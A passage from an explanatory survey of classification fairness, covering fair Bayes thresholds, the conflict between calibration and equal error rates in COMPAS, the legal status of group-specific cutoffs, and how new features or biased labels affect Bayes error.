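This dependence on the data fits Blanzeisky and Cunningham's results. With a fixed number of copies, the US score in one variant ranged from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on the make-up of the data. When they chose the number by cross-validation, which tests each option on held-out training cases, both variants brought the score close to 1 on artificial data, but one still overshot by about 10% on the census data. A version of SMOTE restricted to the disadvantaged group helped little on the artificial data.

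They also report that one variant raised balanced accuracy from 60.3% to 62.8% on the artificial data. Lowering the threshold also raises balanced accuracy, without any new information. In the example for women, moving it from 0.50 to 0.285 raises balanced accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 90.4% to 88.8%. Blanzeisky and Cunningham list a separate threshold for the minority as a possible remedy but do not report testing it, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the artificial cases do anything that a threshold would not.

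Raking and relabelling, a related method from research on rare classes, uses weights to select the common-class cases that most resemble the rare class, relabels them as rare and retrains the classifier. *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026) uses the same weights to adjust the decision rule instead, which avoids putting false labels in the training data.

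### The best classifier under a fairness constraint

So far the aim has been to predict the right number of positives in each group. A builder may instead want to limit how much the classifier's results differ between groups. Under equal opportunity, the classifier must correctly identify nearly the same share of actual positives in each group. Under demographic parity, it must label nearly the same share of each group as positive. The fair Bayes classifier is the rule that makes the fewest errors while satisfying the chosen constraint.

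It uses a separate threshold on η for each group. Changing one person's label from negative to positive changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η. It also raises her group's true positive rate, by more when η is large and when the group has few positives. The best rule trades these two effects at a single exchange rate, λ. Let p₁ be the share of the whole population who are positive members of the group with the higher true positive rate, and p₀ the same share for the other group. As Sharma and colleagues set out, the thresholds for equal opportunity are

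1 ÷ (2 − λ/p₁) and 1 ÷ (2 + λ/p₀).

For demographic parity, the thresholds are 1/2 + λ/(2g₁) and 1/2 − λ/(2g₀), where g₁ and g₀ are the groups' shares of the population. When λ is zero, both thresholds equal 1/2. As λ grows, the first rises and the second falls until the gap is as small as required.

The table applies these rules to the men and women in the bell-curve example, where men are two thirds of the population. The rule in the second row corrects each group's count separately, without a fairness constraint.

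| Rule | Threshold, men / women | Positives found, men / women | Labelled positive, men / women | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.50 / 0.50 | 57% / 26% | 23.8% / 4.3% | 16.1% |
| Right count in each group | 0.41 / 0.285 | 67% / 49% | 30.0% / 11.0% | 17.1% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.58 / 0.285 | 49% / 49% | 19.0% / 11.0% | 16.9% |
| Demographic parity | 0.64 / 0.21 | 42% / 59% | 15.6% / 15.6% | 18.2% |

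Even with a US score of 1 in both groups, positive women are less likely than positive men to be found, because the right number of positive labels can go to the wrong people. Equal opportunity closes that gap, partly by finding fewer positive men. It is also the same as the group-blind rule from the earlier example. The thresholds of 0.58 and 0.285 on η both correspond to a cutoff of 1.53 on the feature x, so the rule can be applied without knowing anyone's sex. The two rules coincide because of label shift.

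Because the curves are not known for real data, Sharma and colleagues estimate the best possible trade-off from soft labels, which they split into two sets. They use the first set to estimate the group shares and base rates, which determine the thresholds for a chosen λ. They use the second to estimate the error and the gap between groups that those thresholds produce. They then vary λ, halving its range repeatedly, to trace the whole trade-off curve from the Bayes classifier to exact equality.

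The demographic-parity threshold can be hard to estimate precisely when a group is small. The number of soft labels that guarantees a given precision can grow with the inverse fourth power of the group's share, so halving the share can multiply that number by sixteen. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the estimates varied little between runs in the reported tests.

For demographic parity, but not for equal opportunity, one competing method usually gave a curve below the estimate. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the method's use of a different lower bound, which may be lower than any classifier can reach. On the Adult data, the soft labels came from a trained model, so the estimate is a limit only for rules that use that model's scores. A better model could go below it.

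*The Pokémon Theorem* computes the most informative rule with exactly equal true and false positive rates across groups on the Adult data, the Broward County records and Californian census data. In all 30 combinations of data set and random split, this rule was as informative about the harder-to-predict group as the best threshold on that group's scores. Equalizing the error rates therefore reduced informativeness only for the group that was easier to predict.

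### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk score behind the Broward County records, gave a high-risk label to Black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as to white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both claims were true. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across those groups.

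A short version of the first proof uses only averages. Suppose that a score is calibrated in each group, so that a group's average score equals its base rate b. Suppose also that positives have the same average score m₁ in both groups, and negatives the same average m₀. Then b = b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀, which rearranges to

b(1 − m₁) = (1 − b)m₀.

m₀ must equal 0.43 × (1 − m₁) when the base rate is 30% and 0.12 × (1 − m₁) when it is 11%. Both can hold only if m₀ is 0 and m₁ is 1, which requires the score to predict every outcome perfectly, and that is impossible where classes overlap.

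*The Pokémon Theorem* extends the conflict to three notions of fairness. Independence means that scores have the same distribution in both groups. Separation means that, among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in both groups. Sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups, and calibration within groups is one form of it. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, a score that satisfies separation and sufficiency must predict the outcome perfectly, and no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency.

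These are all-or-nothing results. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how large the violations have to be. Their identity covers any score that is calibrated in the whole population:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives).

Miscalibration is the average difference in outcomes between people in the two groups who have the same score. Imbalance is the average difference in scores between people in the two groups who have the same outcome. Both averages give more weight to scores and outcomes where the groups are well mixed.

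The training course with two groups of applicants illustrates the identity. Group 2 accounts for 20% of the passes and 33% of the fails. The exact scores have a mean squared error of 0.131, so the right-hand side is about −0.017. Because the scores are calibrated in both groups, all of this must appear as imbalance. Although every score is correct, the average score among applicants who pass is 0.33 in Group 2 and 0.49 in Group 1. Among those who fail, it is 0.13 in Group 2 and 0.19 in Group 1.

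Changing a model without making it more accurate can therefore only move unfairness from one form to another, and making it less accurate increases the total. On the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods that reduced one form tended to increase both another form and the total. But a disadvantage among positives can cancel an advantage among negatives in the total, so a small total doesn't prove that the score is fair to either set of people. This version of the identity also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes.

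Calibrated scores do not guarantee calibrated labels either. In the same example, the Bayes classifier predicts a fail for everyone below band D. Among applicants with that label, 20% in Group 1 and 14% in Group 2 pass, so the label means something different in each group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, show that a single threshold generally has this effect even when applied to the true probabilities. They construct the most accurate rule whose labels mean the same in every group. This rule differs by group and usually makes some decisions at random.

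### The dispute over group thresholds

People disagree about whether the threshold a person has to meet should depend on her group. The dispute matters only where the label decides something for her. Nobody in a voter file loses a benefit when a vendor matches its totals, but an applicant for a loan or a job may lose one.

One view, argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, is that people with the same chance of a positive outcome should get the same decision, provided that the estimated chances are accurate. The rule in the table above that gives the right count in each group breaks this principle, because it gives a woman with a true probability of 0.35 a positive label and a man with the same probability a negative one. Lower thresholds can also harm the people they are meant to help. About half of the women labeled positive at the threshold of 0.285 are false positives, and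 if a positive label means getting a loan, some of them will get one they cannot repay.

The other side can point out that applying the same probability threshold to everyone requires stronger evidence from members of the group with the lower base rate. In the bell-curve example, the Bayes classifier requires an x of 1.31 from a man and 2.14 from a woman. A single cutoff of 1.53 treats equal evidence alike, but it amounts to a probability threshold of 0.58 for men and 0.285 for women. So an appeal to "the same standard for everyone" does not settle the matter without specifying what has to be the same. The disagreement is about whether a group's base rate may count against an individual member, and it is strongest where past discrimination lowered that base rate.

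In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has since 1991 prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) gives the example of a city that weights a written test at 75% and a field test at 25% for white candidates, and reverses the weights for others. This would violate Title VII even if the city did it to avoid a discriminatory result. An employer who used thresholds of 0.41 for men and 0.285 for women would also risk violating it.

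The doctrine of disparate impact, a different part of the law, has pushed employers to reduce disparities. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. Kim and Eisler (2026) note that a plaintiff must identify the particular employment practice that causes the disparity, and that the Supreme Court extended the doctrine to housing in 2015. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American advocacy groups, argues in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) that disparate impact liability gives developers a reason to test for discriminatory results and to adjust their training data and models.

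That pressure has weakened. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, issued an opinion that aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related. Under the opinion, employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and a plaintiff must also prove that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity. Banks (2026) reports a second opinion from the same month, which concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for disparate impact. These opinions state the executive branch's position and do not bind the courts.

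Changes to the training data fall between the two rules. If the model receives group membership, oversampling one group's positives is mathematically equivalent to lowering that group's threshold, although no one writes down a second cutoff. If the model is group-blind, every applicant faces the same rule, and oversampling shifts it for everyone whose features resemble those of the oversampled positives. The law review article *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts and agencies accept certain fairness techniques of this kind, so that an employer can reduce a disparate impact without becoming liable for treating people differently by group.

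## Lowering the limit by measuring more

Moving a threshold replaces some false positives with false negatives, or the reverse, because everyone's true probability stays the same. A developer whose model is already close to the Bayes classifier can reduce both only by measuring something new about people. Bayes error is irreducible for a given set of features, but new features can lower it. Chen and colleagues describe the noise in an outcome as the effect of unobserved variables, some of which could be measured.

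### Why another feature cannot raise the Bayes error

Suppose a developer adds a feature z to the features x. Among people with the same x, the old true probability η(x) is the average of the new ones, η(x, z), weighted by how many of these people have each value of z. Without z, the Bayes classifier gives them all the same label. With z, it could still do so and make the same number of mistakes, so choosing the best label separately for each value of z can only do as well or better:

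average over z of min(η(x, z), 1 − η(x, z)) ≤ min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

This is true at every x, so it is also true of the average over everyone. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) proves the result this way.

In a population where everyone has η = 0.4, the Bayes classifier labels nobody positive, and its error is 0.40. If a new feature splits the population evenly into people with η = 0.8 and people with η = 0, the Bayes classifier labels the first half positive and is wrong about 20% of them, so the error falls to 0.10. Predicted positives rise from 0% to 50% of people, while 40% are actually positive. The US score therefore rises from 0 to 1.25, and the classifier now mildly over-predicts positives.

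The Bayes error falls only if the new feature moves some people across 1/2. If it had split them into halves with probabilities 0.45 and 0.35, every label would have stayed negative and the error would still be 0.40, though the scores would have improved slightly. *Is the learner or the summary the limit?* (2026), a paper about cosmic-ray detectors, proves that a new measurement lowers the smallest achievable squared error by exactly the mean squared change in the best prediction. The reduction is 0.16 for the split into 0.8 and 0, and 0.0025 for the split into 0.45 and 0.35.

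Processing the existing features adds no new information. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) explains that a transformation can only raise the Bayes error or leave it unchanged. For instance, replacing a number with its absolute value merges people at −2 with people at 2, who may have opposite outcomes.

The guarantee covers only errors, so under-prediction can get worse. In the earlier example, 24% of people have a true probability of 0.62 and the rest have 0.12, which gives a US score of 1. Suppose a new feature splits the 24% into equal halves with true probabilities of 0.79 and 0.45. The Bayes error falls from 18.2% to 17.0%, but the classifier now labels only 12% of people positive, and the US score drops to 0.50.

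Adding a feature can also make a group-blind classifier less accurate for one group. Suppose the feature that splits people into true probabilities of 0.8 and 0 works in the opposite direction for a minority that makes up 20% of the population. People with the feature then have an average true probability of 0.64 and those without it 0.16, so the classifier labels everyone with the feature positive and everyone else negative. Overall error falls from 40% to 26%, but the minority's error rises from 40% to 90%. If the classifier also uses group membership, the error is 10% for both groups.

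### Whom to measure

New measurements take money and time, so it matters where a developer makes them. In the training-course example, suppose an interview can divide a test band into applicants with a true 0.8 probability of passing and applicants with none. The table shows the Bayes classifier's results for the two groups of applicants from the earlier example after interviews in different bands.

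| Bands interviewed | Interviews | Bayes error | US, Group 1 | US, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| C | 200 | 12% | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| B | 300 | 13.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B and C | 500 | 7.5% | 1.17 | 1.04 |

Interviewing band C halves the false negative rate from 67% to 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 achieves the same reduction, but it raises the false positive rate to 18%, compared with 5% with the interviews. Interviewing band C also reduces errors at the lowest cost, because its applicants' probabilities of passing are closest to 1/2. It helps Group 2 less, because most of that group's passes are in the lower bands. Interviewing band B costs more and prevents fewer mistakes, but it closes the gap between the groups entirely. The most accurate use of a measurement budget may therefore not be the one that helps the under-predicted group most.

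With real data, nobody knows whose true probability lies near 1/2, but disagreement between models can suggest who those people are. When Cooper and colleagues retrained random forests on resampled Broward County records, two forests agreed less than 70% of the time about roughly half of the defendants, and only about 50% of the time about nearly a quarter of them. Such people are candidates for a fuller assessment. Some of the disagreement may come from having too few training records, in which case adding more defendants would help as much as adding more facts about each one.

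### More people or more features

Chen and colleagues used learning curves to tell whether a dataset needs more records or more variables. The Adult data needed both. A tenfold larger training set shrank the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%, but the fitted curves level off at a gap of about 0.04, which more records of the same kind would not remove.

In another test, they predicted the star ratings of book reviews from the text. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, which made up only 18% of the reviews. Adding more words as features lowered the error for both groups but did not close the gap. Adding reviews of women's books, while holding the number of reviews of men's books fixed, lowered the error for women's books far below the error for men's.

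One way to find where a feature may be missing is to look for clusters of people in which the error rates of two groups differ most. In the Adult data, the clearest case was executives and managers, who make up 12% of the records. Among them, a random forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in all other occupations, where the forest missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men.

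Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help. This is plausible, since a single category covers both the manager of a shop and the head of a bank. But the gap in false negative rates could also arise with equally informative features. If a larger share of the male managers earn over $50,000, the same forest would miss a smaller share of the men who do, as the bell-curve examples showed. Recording finer categories and checking whether the women's false negative rate falls would test Chen and colleagues' explanation.

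The intensive-care study gives clearer evidence of missing features. The researchers sorted the clinical notes into 50 topics, based on words that tend to occur together, and compared error rates by ethnic group within each topic. Error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups for patients with cancer-related notes, and from 5% to 20% for cardiac patients. More training data did not clearly reduce the errors for cancer patients, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and a fuller medical history. They did not test whether these would narrow the gap. The results also do not show that deaths were under-predicted unequally, because the margins of error for the five ethnic groups' false negative rates largely overlapped.

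Newer methods search for such clusters automatically. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in 223,228 chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts about the patients and images, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across groups that an algorithm found in the images' learned features. This confirms that large gaps can exist within the usual categories. The results do not identify the cause of these gaps, and a search for the worst subgroup will turn up some gaps by chance.

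### Aleatoric and epistemic discrimination

Wang and colleagues divide a gap into epistemic discrimination, which better modelling can remove, and aleatoric discrimination, which it cannot. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices made in building the model and from imperfect knowledge of the best fair rule. Aleatoric discrimination remains even when the developer knows the data distribution perfectly. They measure it by the best accuracy possible under a given fairness requirement, the same limit used in the earlier comparison of fairness methods. Without such a requirement, this limit is the accuracy of the Bayes classifier.

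Their calculation uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which also generalises the proof about added features. One set of measurements is more informative than another if the second can be produced by processing the first, possibly with some randomness. The more informative set can then achieve every combination of error rates that the less informative one can. An extra feature therefore helps or does no harm, however much weight is given to false negatives relative to false positives.

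Erasing entries from a record is processing of this kind. Wang and colleagues erased each feature of the men's records in the Adult data with 10% probability, and each feature of the women's with 10%, 50% or 70% probability, then filled the gaps with the most common value. They repeated the experiment by race on the Broward County records. As they erased more of the women's and Black defendants' records, the highest accuracy achievable with similar error rates across groups fell, and so did the accuracy of a standard method for making classifiers fairer.

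This experiment changed only how much the records contained, not the people they described. The paper's description of aleatoric discrimination as "inherent in the data distribution" therefore cannot mean that it is inherent in the people. Developers can try new algorithms to reduce the epistemic part of discrimination and better records to reduce the aleatoric part. The researchers recommend collecting data when one group has far more missing features.

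### Are some patients harder to diagnose?

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) make the same division for medicine in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. They argue that a model may do worse for a group either because it falls short of the best achievable performance for that group or because the best achievable performance is lower. They call the second case a difference in task difficulty, which is a difference in Bayes error.

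Two things can make outcomes harder to predict for one group than for another. A measurement can be noisier in some patients, as when body fat lowers the quality of an abdominal ultrasound, or an unrecorded cause can matter more in one group. Hormone levels vary more in women than in men, so a diagnosis that depends on them is harder for women if nobody measures them. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, which complicates prediction.

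Petersen and colleagues' main example is an earlier study of chest X-rays in which models did worse on women for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), even when the training images came only from women. They thought that breast tissue, which obscures part of the lungs, might explain this. A month later, two of them published evidence against this explanation with Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. The new study used two public collections of X-rays, kept one image per patient, and trained models on sets with no women, half women and only women.

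For pneumothorax, the models did better on men in one collection and better on women in the other, regardless of the ratio of men to women in the training data. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, did not close the gap. When Weng and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only on one collection's test images. If anatomy were the main cause, the gap should have favored the same sex in both collections. They conclude that something specific to each data set causes the gap, and they found signs that many of the "no finding" labels were wrong.

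*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examines one such factor, the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Models were more likely to predict no pneumothorax when a patient had no drain, and they did worse on pneumothorax patients without one. A visible drain lowers the Bayes error on archived images, but it can't help a model diagnose a patient whose doctor has not yet made the diagnosis. A low Bayes error in a data set therefore does not always mean that the task is easy in the clinic.

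*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found little sign that images from some racial groups were harder to classify. It tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at each of two hospitals, and none showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. When all patients shared a single threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap was 12 extra false positives per 100 healthy images at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

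Equal AUC with unequal false positive rates suggests that one group's scores are higher overall, which a developer can address by adjusting the threshold, without new measurements. However, the groups were small enough that the tests would often have missed an AUC gap of about 0.06. A real difference in difficulty is more likely between age groups, since AUC differed significantly between age bands within hospitals in 64 of the 117 classifiers.

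### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

In all these arguments, error means error in predicting the recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor proxy for what the decision is about, the classifier can fail even when the Bayes error is zero. Suppose that 40% of the people in a group are ill and that their symptoms identify them perfectly. Suppose also that 60% of the ill live near a clinic and have high medical costs, while the rest live far away and have low costs. A developer who wants to find ill people uses high cost as the outcome.

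Given symptoms alone, an ill person has a 0.6 probability of high cost. The Bayes classifier labels every ill person positive, which is wrong about cost for 16% of the group and right about illness for everyone. When the developer adds distance from the clinic, the classifier predicts cost perfectly, so the Bayes error falls from 16% to zero and the US score, measured against the cost labels, is 1. But the classifier now misses the 40% of ill people whose cost is low. The proof that another feature cannot raise the Bayes error still holds, because it is about errors in predicting cost.

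*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) recommends leaving out a feature if, once the other features are known, it is related in opposite directions to the recorded outcome and to the true one. The paper's example is neighbourhood in a score that predicts arrest as a stand-in for crime. People in heavily policed areas are arrested more often for the same behaviour. If two people have identical criminal records, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably offended less but is more likely to be arrested again.

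Later work also shows that extra features can do harm when labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues found in 2025 that wrong labels for a disadvantaged group widened the gap in true positive rates most in data sets whose other features revealed group membership. Where those features revealed little about membership, as in the Broward County records, even the most extreme relabelling produced no significant gap. Removing strong proxies for group membership reduced the harm.

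The commercial health score from the earlier section is the best-known real case. Its predictions of cost were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients, so an audit against costs would not have revealed a problem. Modenesi and colleagues re-examined the case in 2026 and found that the choice of outcome can also distort comparisons between the sexes. Their own model trained on costs over-predicted women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while an otherwise identical model trained on conditions showed no detectable gap. They caution that an audit against the recorded outcome cannot reveal bias in the outcome itself. They could detect that bias because the records also contained a count of illnesses.

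Random label errors have the opposite effect, making a task look harder than it is. If a clerk enters the wrong outcome for 10% of people at random, a true Bayes error of 10% appears as 18%. FeeBee uses the same arithmetic to test estimators. Petersen and colleagues cite an analysis in which the oldest patients had the most label errors in standard chest X-ray data. An analyst could mistake these errors for a harder diagnosis and look for new features, which cannot remove label errors.

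### Is a gap from unmeasured features unfair?

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) asks whether a model is unfair if it performs worse in a group whose anatomy makes a diagnosis harder. Chen and colleagues assume that the differences they measure are discriminatory, but acknowledge that people may not consider them so in some domains.

The case against calling it unfair is that the model uses the information as well as possible for everyone. In the training course, two applicants from the same test band get the same prediction whatever their group, and nobody loses anything because of group membership. Without new information, the developer can equalise the errors only by making the predictions worse for the better-served group. Petersen and colleagues find this especially hard to defend in medicine, where it means worse diagnoses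 for some patients without improving anyone else's.

Those who call it unfair can reply that somebody chose the features. Somebody decided what to ask on an entrance test that lets the classifier find 38% of the applicants who would pass in Group 1 but only 17% in Group 2. An applicant from Group 2 who would have passed has a complaint against the people who made these decisions, even if the classifier used the answers perfectly. Wang and colleagues use the word "discrimination" even for the part that no algorithm can remove. Petersen and colleagues think equal performance is worth pursuing and often achievable if developers collect better data or clinics change their practice.

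Requiring more measurement also creates burdens, which can fall on the group it is meant to help. Closing the gap in the training course requires interviewing a third of Group 2 and 29% of Group 1, and most of those interviewed would still get a negative prediction. In medicine, the new measurement may be a blood test or another scan, and in lending it may be an intrusive question about a household. The gap is hardest to excuse where the missing information is easy to collect or already on file. Where nobody knows what to measure, it remains open whether a prediction that misses so many of a group's positives should be used to make any decisions about its members.
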